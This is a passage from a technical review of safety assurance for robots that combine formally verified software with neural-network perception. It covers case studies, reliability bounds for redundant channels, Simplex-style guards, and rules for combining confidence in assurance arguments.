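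Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, from NASA Ames, Manchester and Maynooth, linked their evidence in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*. The team designed a rover that explores a square grid indoors, visits every unusually hot location and recharges when necessary. They first identified 25 hazards, then wrote 28 requirements. Seven of the requirements needed a logic that can express statements about every location on the grid.

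Three requirements were about the whole rover. The team tried to derive each of them from the guarantees of individual components, using a model checker called Kind2:

- **The rover never runs out of battery.** Kind2 proved this in under 20 seconds.
- **The rover visits every reachable hot location.** Kind2 proved this in minutes for a 3×3 grid and in hours for a 4×4 grid. For larger grids, it had not finished after several days.
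- **The rover never hits an obstacle.** The team could not prove this because they had no model of Vision, the component that detects obstacles.

They did prove part of the collision requirement, that the planner never chooses a route through a square it has listed as an obstacle. They used Event-B, a method that reasons about a system's rules instead of exploring its states. But the list comes from Vision, which the proof does not cover, so if Vision misses a box, the planner can send the rover into it. The paper does not specify how Vision works. In a real rover it could well be a neural network, and the collision requirement would then need test evidence as well as proof.

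The nuclear patrol robot of Abeywickrama and colleagues has a similar boundary. Its "safety wrapper" checks commands from the operator or the navigation software before they reach the motors. The wrapper receives each radiation reading as green, amber or red and sets the robot's speed to match. FDR4 explored only 209 states to show that the wrapper never gets stuck and always responds predictably. The researchers also wrote checks for the order of the waypoints, the changes of speed and the response to a low battery. All of these take the radiation level as given.

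Even here, it is unclear what the designers wanted the robot to do after a red reading. In the model, it halts where it is and waits for someone to recover it, which could leave it in the most radioactive part of the building. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same response as "immediate withdrawal".

### What tests and monitors added

The clearest example of tests correcting a design comes from a robot arm for removing space debris. The arm grips a dead satellite or spent rocket stage by its engine nozzle and pulls it closer. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) set out to verify software that some of them had already written. The software turns a depth image into a cloud of points, groups the points into smooth patches and picks the best patch to grip. It applies standard statistical methods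 afresh to each image and doesn't use a trained neural network.

The software was in Python, so the researchers wrote a second version in Dafny and proved properties of that version. They proved, for example, that any grip the software chooses is one it has calculated, and that it gives a warning if it finds none. They had to write simplified replacements for some Python library functions. Dafny calculates with exact real numbers, whereas the robot's computer rounds them.

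One of their requirements, that the point cloud must never be empty, can be proved without achieving its purpose. A filter removes every point beyond a certain distance, which should leave only the nozzle. If this would remove all the points, the Dafny version returns the original cloud instead. That meets the requirement, but the cloud may consist entirely of background. Tests with the nozzle out of range would be a good way to find out what the robot does with such a cloud.

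The researchers then ran the whole system in a weightless simulation, with a 500 kg spacecraft and a 9 kg target, and it met the requirements they checked. In the laboratory, they used two robot arms, one to do the gripping and the other to move the target as if it were floating. Two requirements now failed:

| Requirement | Original | Problem in the laboratory | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip force | 180 newtons | This was the gripper's maximum, and it could not always reach it | 100–180 newtons |
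| Pulling distance | 0.3–0.5 cm | The arm's safety mode enforced a shorter pull | 0.2–0.5 cm |

(The distances may really be in metres. The log records a bare 0.301, and robots that use this messaging software normally measure in metres.)

A proof about the grip-selection software could not have revealed either problem, because both were limits of the hardware. The researchers based the new force range on experiments and the new distance on similar cases. That is reasonable for a prototype, but relaxing a requirement until the hardware meets it does not show that the relaxed requirement is safe. A safety case for a real mission would need evidence that 100 newtons is enough to hold the heaviest and most awkward target.

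Farrell and colleagues also reduced the grip force to 40 newtons to test whether their runtime monitors would detect it. The target slipped out of the gripper, and the monitors reported violations of both the force and the pulling requirements. However, the monitors were reading log files after the event. In the log, the target comes loose right after the low force reading, so a live monitor would have had very little time to act.

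Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. One was that the target must be motionless, which held in the experiments because the researchers never set it moving. In orbit, the spacecraft would have to check that the target was motionless.

The Curiosity monitors have a different weakness. They check that the rover's description of the conditions agrees with its sensor readings, so if the wind sensor sticks at 2 during a storm, they will miss the fault unless the rover has a second source of information about the wind. Similarly, a monitor that compares a neural network's output with the agent's beliefs can detect a fault in the connection between them, but not that the network has missed a pallet.

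### The projects with a learned component

*Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case for a robotic glovebox. A glovebox is a sealed container in which people handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. In this one, two robot arms would identify, cut, clean and package radioactive samples, and cameras and a neural network trained on labelled images would recognise the objects. The arms and the vision software existed, but the autonomous system that combined them was hypothetical, a strawman like Anderson's boat. It fed into ONR's work on how to regulate AI.

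The developers followed SACE, a process from the University of York for building a safety case for a whole autonomous system. (AMLAS, also from York, covers only the machine-learning component.) SACE has eight stages, from describing where the system will operate to verifying the finished design. In the second stage, engineers list each decision the system makes and compare the real situation with what the system believes. For example:

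1. The arm is carrying an object, and its own mounting frame is in the way.
2. The system believes the path is clear, so the arm keeps moving.
3. The arm hits the frame and could break the glovebox's seal.
4. The arm must therefore keep a safe distance from the frame.
5. The vision system may then need a requirement of its own, such as how reliably it must detect the frame.

This process is a good way to find out which of the network's errors matter. Salay and colleagues found that safety-case templates often lack this link between errors and harm. It also gives engineers a reason to define each interface predicate in terms of possible harm before anyone labels an image.

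But Mulvana and colleagues had completed only the first two stages and begun the third. They report no error rate for the network and no formal proof, so their work doesn't show how to combine the two. The work was also slower than they had hoped. They cut the analysis to four tasks, such as grasping an object and preparing to cut a sample, because the full set would have taken too long. SACE gave them no method for checking that they had covered every relevant environmental condition, so they relied on peer review. They expect autonomy to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance, at least at first.

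They also found that many of the planned autonomous decisions did not need to be autonomous, because a fixed sequence of steps would work just as well. Each replacement leaves one fewer autonomous decision to justify in the safety case, and may mean the developers don't need to test a network at all.

Other fields have also produced few examples. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that compared 11 case studies, including the debris-grasping arm, and describes machine learning as "not central" in eight of them.

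The project closest to joining both kinds of evidence is an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables. Neural networks label the parts of its sonar images. Its developers formally verified these networks and some of the vehicle's overall behaviour, tested it in simulation, and set out an assurance argument in Goal Structuring Notation. The vehicle has to cope with currents, poor communications and no satellite positioning, and the workshop report lists uncertainty about the environment as unsolved. This gap is serious because results about a network's response to particular sonar images do not show how often it will be right in murky water.

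### Joining the results

Bourbouh and colleagues used an assurance case as the place where results from different tools meet, so they did not have to translate every model into a common language. They built it in AdvoCATE, a NASA tool that generates the outline of an argument from a list of hazards and requirements. For the battery requirement, the argument needs four claims:

- The formal version of the requirement means the same as the English.
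- The verification tool is trustworthy.
- The different models all describe the same design.
- The tool's result is valid, given its assumptions about the other components.

The team had to support some of these claims by reading and comparing documents, paying close attention to the wording. For example, one English requirement was for the rover to head for the charger "whenever" its recharge signal is on. The formal version applies only at the moment the signal switches on, so a rover that set off for the charger and then changed course could still comply with it. The formal-methods and assurance experts had to cooperate closely to collect the evidence, and they did most of this work without a systematic procedure.

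The same structure could include test results. Under the collision requirement, engineers could add a claim that Vision misses at most 1 obstacle in 10,000, supported by trials. The requirement that the rover "shall not collide" would then have to become a limit on how often it collides, because tests cannot show that it never will. The team's requirements language could not express probabilities, and they identified this as a feature to add.

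The PRISM half of the patrol robot's model includes the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone on any one move. In this study that number is a setting, but if a neural network had to recognise the zones, the engineers could estimate it from trials. With a probability of 1 in 1,000 per move, the robot would enter a forbidden zone in about one of every 250 four-move patrols. The model assumes that this probability is the same on every move, whatever happened earlier. The engineers would need to check that assumption before relying on the result, because a network that misreads a warning sign once will probably misread it again.

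Abeywickrama and colleagues listed 17 properties for PRISM to check. The automatic updates prevent the assurance case from citing outdated results for these properties, but it could still cite a result for the wrong property. For example, the English description of one property says that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its cautious mode. The accompanying formula only requires that, at some point in every mission, the robot is in cautious mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that ignored ten warnings and responded to the eleventh would satisfy this formula, while a safe robot that never encountered radiation would fail it.

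The rest of the framework, including the monitors that would reopen claims, is still a plan. After a software update, engineers would use each claim's cost estimate to decide which evidence to renew first. The researchers also hope to include learned components later. Retraining a network would then be a hard test of the framework, because it could invalidate a lot of test evidence at once.

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows in general how to combine the results of different verification techniques. They ask whether some techniques justify more confidence than others, whether anyone can calculate an overall confidence figure, and how to be sure that two techniques are checking the same property. The projects above suggest that the last question needs attention first, since a combined figure would mean little if the English requirement and the formula disagreed.

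The workshop report sets a cautious timetable, with standard templates for evidence expected within 10 years, reusable patterns for assurance cases in 10 to 20, and certified systems that combine symbolic and neural components after that. The workshop took place in June 2024, before language models made formal proofs much easier to produce, so work on the symbolic components could go considerably faster than expected. Gathering realistic test data for the neural components will still take time, and according to the report, the reliability of a system made from many parts is "heavily influenced by the least reliable component".

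## When does the least reliable component limit the whole system?

The least reliable component limits the reliability of a robot whose symbolic core gets all its beliefs from a neural network. A second channel or a guard can make the system much more reliable than the network, but only if that channel or guard still works when the network fails.

### When the core depends on the network

Suppose the drum-store network has a pfd of 2 × 10⁻² and the core has a pfd of 10⁻². Stopping safely requires both to work. The chance of failing to stop safely is at most the sum of the two figures, 0.03, even if the failures are related, because the sum includes any overlap twice. The chance is also at least the larger figure, 0.02, as long as one component's error never cancels the other's.

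| Network pfd | Core pfd | System pfd, at least | System pfd, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | 0.0201 |
| 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 0.01 | 0.012 |

Making the core a hundred times more reliable only reduces the upper limit from 0.03 to about 0.02. Making the network ten times more reliable instead reduces it to 0.012, and the core then becomes the less reliable component. A longer chain may have no single component that limits the system. For example, ten components with a pfd of 10⁻³ each can add up to 10⁻².

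A proof does not give a failure rate, so the core's 10⁻⁴ is an upper bound based on the chance that the core contains any dangerous fault. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the core's chance of failing on a particular demand cannot be higher.

### Why two channels fail together

In a one-out-of-two (1oo2) arrangement, the robot hits an obstacle only if both channels miss it. If each channel has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻² and they fail independently, the system's pfd is 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains why engineers cannot assume independence. Some demands are harder than others, so if one channel fails, the demand is probably a hard one, and the other channel is more likely to fail too.

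For example, suppose 10% of obstacles are hard to detect. Each of the two channels misses one in ten of these and none of the rest, so each has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻². Together they miss one in a hundred of the hard obstacles, which is 10⁻³ of all obstacles. That is ten times the 10⁻⁴ expected if the channels failed independently across all obstacles.

The general formula for the system's pfd is

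pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where θ is a channel's chance of failing on a particular demand. The covariance measures how far the two channels find the same demands difficult. In the example it is 9 × 10⁻⁴, nine times the product of the pfds. For real systems, hardly anyone knows its value.

Experiments support this reasoning. Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found substantial common failures. Diversity helped in both experiments, but the failures were far from independent.

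### Correlated errors between neural networks

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation between errors in pairs of image classifiers. The correlation coefficient, ρ, is 0 if the networks' errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. If both networks have the same small probability of failure on demand, *p*, the chance that both fail is about ρ*p* + *p*².

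| Images | ρ, same training data | ρ, separate training data |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | 0.71 | 0.57–0.58 |
| Small colour photographs | 0.73–0.74 | 0.65–0.66 |

Changing the networks' architecture or starting weights made almost no difference. Even with separate training data, when one network misread a letter, the other misread it about 62% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 10%. If two networks each had a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻² and their failures had a correlation of 0.58, their joint pfd would be about 5.8 × 10⁻³, so adding the second network would cut failures by less than half.

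The researchers then penalised the networks during training for making the same mistakes. A mild penalty reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A severe penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks fell from 91% to 72%.

Errors were most strongly correlated on the images where the networks were most confident, with coefficients close to 1. Some of these shared errors could be correct answers to mislabelled images. Even so, agreement between two confident networks is weaker evidence than it seems.

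These small networks misread about one letter in ten and misclassified about a third of the photographs, so the coefficients may not apply to a modern obstacle detector. But anyone who claims a lower correlation has to demonstrate it. Gottschalk and colleagues show that, as Butler and Finelli found for conventional software, doing so takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. They estimate that showing a self-driving car's perception to be safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Testing two independent networks separately would reduce that to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 would raise it to 37 billion.

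Using different sensors should help more. Gottschalk and colleagues simulated this by showing networks the same three-dimensional digit from different directions, which lowered the correlation but not enough to justify treating the networks as independent. A camera and a laser scanner differ more than two views of a digit do, but according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), different sensing principles can reduce shared weaknesses without eliminating them. Thick dust in the drum store, for example, could affect both sensors.

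There is similar evidence for language models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and found that models that produce their outputs in similar ways tend to be wrong in the same way. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that even very different models can fail together if they all read the same faulty evidence. Likewise, two unrelated networks in a robot can both fail if they receive images through the same dirty lens.

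### A channel that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two figures without assuming that the channels fail independently. The idea came from assessing the Sizewell B reactor's protection systems. Nobody could plausibly claim that the primary system's roughly 100,000 lines of code were free of faults, but the secondary system's simple hardware might have had no design faults.

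Call the complex, tested channel A and the simple, verified channel B. Let *p*_A be A's pfd, and let *p*_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the chance of system failure is at most the chance that A fails *and* B is imperfect.
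3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, the same for every demand. Once *p*_A and *p*_B are known, A's failure on one demand gives no information about it.
4. The chance of system failure is therefore at most *p*_A × *p*_B.

If channel A has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻² and there is a 10⁻² chance that channel B is imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁴. This bound holds even when some demands are hard, because a perfect channel handles those too. It is also cautious, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

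For a robot, the most important condition is that the verified channel does not take its inputs from the neural network. Suppose channel B is a verified agent that gets its obstacle data from the network in channel A. When the network misses a pallet, both channels fail. Because B can fail this way however thoroughly engineers have verified the agent, it is certain to be imperfect, so *p*_B is 1 and the bound is no better than A's own pfd.

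Perfection means that the whole channel never fails dangerously. This is a stronger property than having a correct proof, because the proof could be about the wrong specification. Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for the probability of imperfection after thorough verification, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience of assessing it in practice. They leave out random hardware failures, which need a separate calculation.

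The channels can still share a cause of failure, such as a faulty power supply or a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby give this a probability *C*, which makes the limit

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B.

With *C* = 10⁻⁵, *p*_A = 10⁻³ and *p*_B = 10⁻², the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, likewise concludes that even a small common cause can dominate when the separate failure probabilities are low.

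An Airbus A340 came close to this kind of failure in 2005, when two engines stopped because their tanks had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The computer controlling fuel transfer could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Both the fuel transfer and the warning failed because they relied on the same wrong criterion for a healthy computer.

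The bound is harder to apply to obstacle detection, even when channel B has its own sensor. Littlewood and Rushby argue that perfection is the wrong concept for sensors, because a reading matches the physical event better on some demands than others. A sonar may detect every concrete wall but miss an object that absorbs sound. Engineers have to estimate a pfd for such a sensor, and the problem of shared hard demands returns. The bound therefore works better for hazards with a simple physical sign, such as a whisker touching a wall, than for those that require the robot to interpret a scene.

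### Guards for neural networks

A guard can keep a system safe without doing the network's whole job. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, verified controller takes over before the machine reaches a state it could not recover from.

For this arrangement, Littlewood and Rushby limit the rate of dangerous failures to

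*M* + *F* × *p*_B,

where *F* is the main system's failure rate, *p*_B is the probability that the guard is imperfect, and *M* is the rate of failures in anything they share. If the network causes a dangerous command every 100 hours and *p*_B is 10⁻³, the limit is 10⁻⁵ per hour plus *M*. With a network ten times worse, it is 10⁻⁴ per hour plus *M*. The guard makes the network's failures much less harmful, but their frequency still matters.

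Classic Simplex guards only against faults in the main controller. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues point out that the main controller and its verified backup rely on the same interpretation of the sensor data. In a self-driving car, a neural network usually provides that interpretation, so a missed obstacle would mislead both controllers.

#### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the guard its own obstacle detector, which uses a laser scanner (lidar) and a geometric algorithm that looks for sudden changes of slope between neighbouring laser points. The researchers derived how tall an obstacle must be at a given distance for the algorithm to distinguish it from the ground. If the network misses an obstacle on a collision course and the guard detects it, the guard brakes.

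They proved that the car always avoids stationary obstacles above a set height that the network misses, as long as its speed is below

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*,

where *a* is the braking deceleration, *L* is the computing delay and *D* is the distance available for stopping. In their simulation, the limit was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 km/h. This corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres, although the lidar's range was 100 metres, because the guarantee of detecting a 0.75-metre obstacle does not extend to the full range.

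The calculation assumes a delay of 0.01 seconds, but the worst-case delays of the guard's two programs added up to nearly 0.05 seconds, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 metres per second. The guarantee also requires the laser beams to return properly, so it doesn't cover some very shiny, dark or transparent objects. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range tenfold and dense fog cuts it a hundredfold, which also lowers the safe speed.

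The team ran 2,400 simulations at different speeds and distances. Below the speed limit, a car whose network had been made to miss the obstacle did as well as one that braked from the start, but above the limit it had more collisions.

They also tested the detector on recordings of real traffic. Among 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic check flagged 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by eye and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and the other 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, leaving no genuine misses. If the obstacles were independent demands, this would support a pfd of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. But the obstacles came from only 16 scenes in clear weather, and many were the same vehicle in successive frames.

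#### The cost of false stops

The guard sometimes braked unnecessarily. In one simulation, the obstacle was in the next lane, and the car braked more with the guard than without it. The effect was small in that test, but Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Synergistic Simplex* that Perception Simplex can substantially reduce performance even when the network is working correctly.

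Chow and colleagues expected such a trade-off. They want a guard that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary, and prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions. They argue that a conventional guard cannot meet all three requirements, because telling a real obstacle from a snowflake takes complicated software.

False alarms can be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, so proving its code correct would not have prevented the reset.

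*Synergistic Simplex* tries to reduce unnecessary braking by letting the guard use some of the neural network's outputs. In the car example, the guard uses the lane markings the network detects. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away.

According to a proof in the paper, the guard must not use the output of any learned component that feeds the network's obstacle detector, because one fault could then disable both the guard and the detector. The guard may use lane detection because the obstacle detector does not depend on it.

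However, the guarantee holds only if the lanes are correct. If the network misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane, the guard may ignore something directly ahead. Bansal and colleagues compare this assumption to assuming that the brakes work, but engineers have better-established ways to test brakes than neural networks. In their example, one neural network detects both lanes and obstacles from the same sensors, so low sun could cause both errors at once.

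#### Certified control

Chow and colleagues require the main controller to send the guard a certificate before driving ahead, containing laser readings that show a clear path. The sensor signs each reading cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to include but cannot forge any. The guard then checks that the readings cover the lane without large gaps. The guard has 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that prepares the certificate.

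The researchers tested this on a model car. When they dropped confetti to imitate snow, the controller filtered it out, and the guard correctly let the car continue. They then made the controller filter out some plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The guard detected the gap in the readings and stopped the car.

With the example settings, the check can rule out obstacles at least 90 cm wide at 96 metres, which is enough for a car but not a motorcycle. A denser set of readings would reveal smaller obstacles but take the guard longer to check. A second version, which checked lane markings in camera images, rejected some genuine lanes because the paint had faded or other cars hid it. Both versions still rely on the sensors and brakes working.

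### An example based on the pond robot

Anderson's Method 2 for the pond robot combines a chain with a pair of parallel detectors. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from a real robot. Suppose the collision sensor has a pfd of 5 × 10⁻³, and the core, the motor controller and the actuators have a pfd of 10⁻³ each. Without any credit for the neural classifier, the total is at most

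5 × 10⁻³ + 3 × 10⁻³ = 8 × 10⁻³,

which is in the SIL 2 range of 10⁻³ to 10⁻².

Now suppose the classifier gets credit for a pfd of 0.1 and fails independently of the sensor. The chance that both miss an obstacle is 0.1 × 5 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the total falls to 3.5 × 10⁻³. This is less than half the original figure but still in the SIL 2 range.

| When the sensor misses an obstacle, the classifier | Both miss | Total pfd, at most |
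|---|---|---|
| Always misses it too (no credit) | 5 × 10⁻³ | 8 × 10⁻³ |
| Misses it half the time | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Misses it one time in ten (independent) | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Never misses it | 0 | 3 × 10⁻³ |

Even with a perfect classifier, the total would still be 3 × 10⁻³ because of the core, the controller and the actuators. To get below 10⁻³ and into the SIL 3 range, the engineers would have to improve those parts as well.

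Demonstrating a pfd of 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 29 demands without a failure. But the calculation depends on how often the classifier fails *when the sensor has already failed*, so all 29 must be demands on which the sensor failed. The sensor misses only one obstacle in 200, so collecting them would take about 5,800 demands, almost as many as the roughly 6,000 needed to test the pair directly for a joint pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The engineers could save time by staging situations that are difficult for the sensor, provided that they know which situations those are.

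## How do researchers compute confidence in an argument with mixed evidence?

Most researchers treat confidence in a claim as the probability that the claim is true. They calculate the top claim's probability from the evidence, but they disagree about which rule to use. The common rules give almost the same result for an argument with one proof and one test result, but their results differ more when the argument also includes the claims that connect the proof to the tests.

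Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) write in *Confidence* that a dependability case supports a claim "at a particular level of confidence". For example, a case might support, with 90% confidence, the claim that the drum-store network misses at most 1 visit in 10,000.

### Three simple rules

Suppose a conclusion needs several claims to be true. There are three simple ways to calculate confidence in it:

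- **Weakest link:** take the lowest confidence among the claims.
- **Product:** multiply the confidences together.
- **Sum of doubts:** add up the doubts and subtract the total from one, stopping at zero.

The argument that the drum-store robot will rarely hit a person depends on seven claims. Suppose the engineers assign a confidence of 0.999 to the proof about the core, 0.90 to the tested miss rate, and 0.95 to each of the other five claims, such as that the predicate means the same thing in the proof and in the tests.

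| Rule | Proof and tests | The other five claims | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Sum of doubts | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The rules make different assumptions about how often the claims are false together. If there are 1,000 equally likely possibilities given everything the engineers know, each of the five claims is false in 50 of them. The weakest-link rule assumes that all five are false in the same 50, so all five are true in the other 950. The sum-of-doubts rule assumes that no two are ever false together, so all five are true in only 750. The product rule assumes that the claims are independent, so learning that one is false doesn't change the engineers' confidence in the others.

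The weakest-link rule therefore gives the highest confidence that probability theory allows when every claim is necessary, and the sum of doubts gives the lowest. These limits are the Fréchet bounds. For the proof and the tests, the bounds are 0.899 and 0.900, because the doubt about the proof is so small that it hardly matters whether it overlaps with the doubt about the tests. The gap is much wider with all seven claims.

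### Choosing a rule to fit the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed Assurance 2.0, used to recommend the product and the sum of doubts. Bloomfield's slides for NCC Group (2024) still listed a "conservative sum of doubts". However, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either rule for general use. In a large argument, both rules make confidence in the top claim very low, and they largely ignore how the argument works. Bloomfield and Rushby now choose a rule according to why a step has several claims. In their example, three claims have confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

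| How the claims support the conclusion | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their dependence is unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All are necessary and independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Chain of conditional probabilities | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate, equally important situation | Average | 0.85 |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but they address the same concerns | Highest confidence | 0.90 |
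| Each supports the whole conclusion independently | Product of doubts | 0.997 |

(The chain uses 0.89 and 0.95 for the later claims, because each is more likely to be true if the earlier ones are.)

The product of doubts suits two kinds of evidence for the *same* claim. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, tests give 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, gives 90%. The doubts are 5% and 10%, so the combined doubt is 0.5% and the combined confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by their confidence in the side claim that the two methods are independent. If that is 90%, the answer is about 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from the tests alone. This is too pessimistic if, at worst, the static analysis adds nothing, since the tests would still support 95%. Allowing for that gives about 99%.

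In the drum store, the proof and the tests support different claims. Multiplying the doubts would give a confidence of 0.9999, but the proof provides no evidence that the network can detect people.

Bloomfield and Rushby's averaging rule works when exactly one of several situations will arise and each claim covers one of them. They also suggest using it for the components of a larger system, but if every component has to work, the average can exceed the upper Fréchet bound. For example, the average of 0.999 and 0.90 is about 0.95, but confidence that both claims are true can't exceed 0.90.

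*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies these calculations to a claim that a developer will take an AI system offline within a week if it becomes dangerous. The developer has to detect a new kind of cyberattack (48% confidence), update the safety case (81%) and remove the system (56%). Adding the doubts gives zero confidence, while multiplying the confidence figures gives 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby later pointed out that the product is exactly right in this case, because each figure already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

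The researchers chose Assurance 2.0 because it was among the most developed methods, but they doubted that it could give a meaningful absolute confidence figure. They hoped it would at least help developers compare arguments. It was not widely used. They cite a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence.

### Ignorance and shared causes

Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor who has seen little evidence leave some of their belief uncommitted, rather than split all of it between "true" and "false". For example, they could assign 0.7 to "the network is good enough", 0.1 to "it is not" and 0.2 to "either". Their belief in the claim is then 0.7, and its plausibility, which includes the uncommitted part, is 0.9.

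Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying their figures, discarding contradictory combinations and scaling up the rest. Two sources with the figures above would raise belief to about 0.90. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, and the choice of rule can change the result considerably.

A Bayesian network represents dependence instead. It is a diagram whose arrows show which facts affect others, with a table of probabilities for each fact. In the drum store, a misunderstood requirement could lead to both the wrong property for the proof and the wrong labels for the tests. A Bayesian network can include that shared cause, which none of the simple rules can. But someone has to supply all the probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the figures in their own example were "plucked from the air", but they think that changing such figures and watching the effect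 can still show engineers where an argument is weak.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested twelve published methods. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, five used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages.

For each method, they first tried to reproduce its inventors' example. They then changed the example to see if the method would give an implausible answer, keeping the original weights and formulas where possible so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the method. They found counterexamples for nine methods. Two of the other three had no example that they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for modification.

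Some of the failures were striking:

- **Hidden weak evidence.** A safety argument covered 21 hazards. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the support for one hazard claim from 0.80 to 0.05, support for the top claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77.
- **Arbitrary divisions.** They then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence about it. Support for the top claim fell from 0.77 to 0.08.
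- **An almost irrelevant hazard list.** In another method, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.1% reduced confidence in safety only from 89% to 86%.
- **Incompetent engineers.** A third method relied on questions such as whether there was information on the staff's competence. Two engineers with a documented history of incompetence could earn their hazard log a very high score.

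The evidence for the methods was thin. For one method, the inventors had run an experiment with 31 master's students but used the same data to set the method's parameters and to assess it. For another method, the inventors had surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation. Graydon and Holloway concluded that there was no plausible justification for relying on any of the methods to decide whether to use a critical system.

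A few extreme counterexamples cannot show how often a method goes wrong in practice. Graydon and Holloway do not claim that the underlying probability theory is wrong, but they put the burden of proof on each method's inventors. They suggest checking whether different analysts get similar answers and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids the counterexamples because engineers must judge the argument logically sound before calculating confidence. At that stage, engineers would reject a hazard claim with support of 0.05. This handles the extreme cases, but someone still has to notice the weak claim and decide how much support is enough. The averaging rule can also hide moderate weaknesses. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, while replacing the stronger claim with ten claims at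 95% raises the average to 90.9%. They consider the example contrived because an argument normally has natural divisions and smaller pieces of evidence would deserve less confidence.

### Counting the doubts

Baconian confidence does not use probabilities. It is named after the philosopher Francis Bacon, who wanted scientists to support a theory by eliminating the alternatives. Engineers list the reasons a claim might be false, then count how many the evidence has ruled out. If they list ten reasons to doubt the drum-store network and rule out eight, their confidence is "eight out of ten", written 8|10. This does not mean the claim has an 80% chance of being true.

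A Baconian assessment shows which doubts remain, such as dim light and people crouching behind drums. But the count gives a trivial doubt as much weight as a serious one, and it changes if someone splits "poor lighting" into five. It also leaves out any doubt nobody thought of, such as the new grey overalls.

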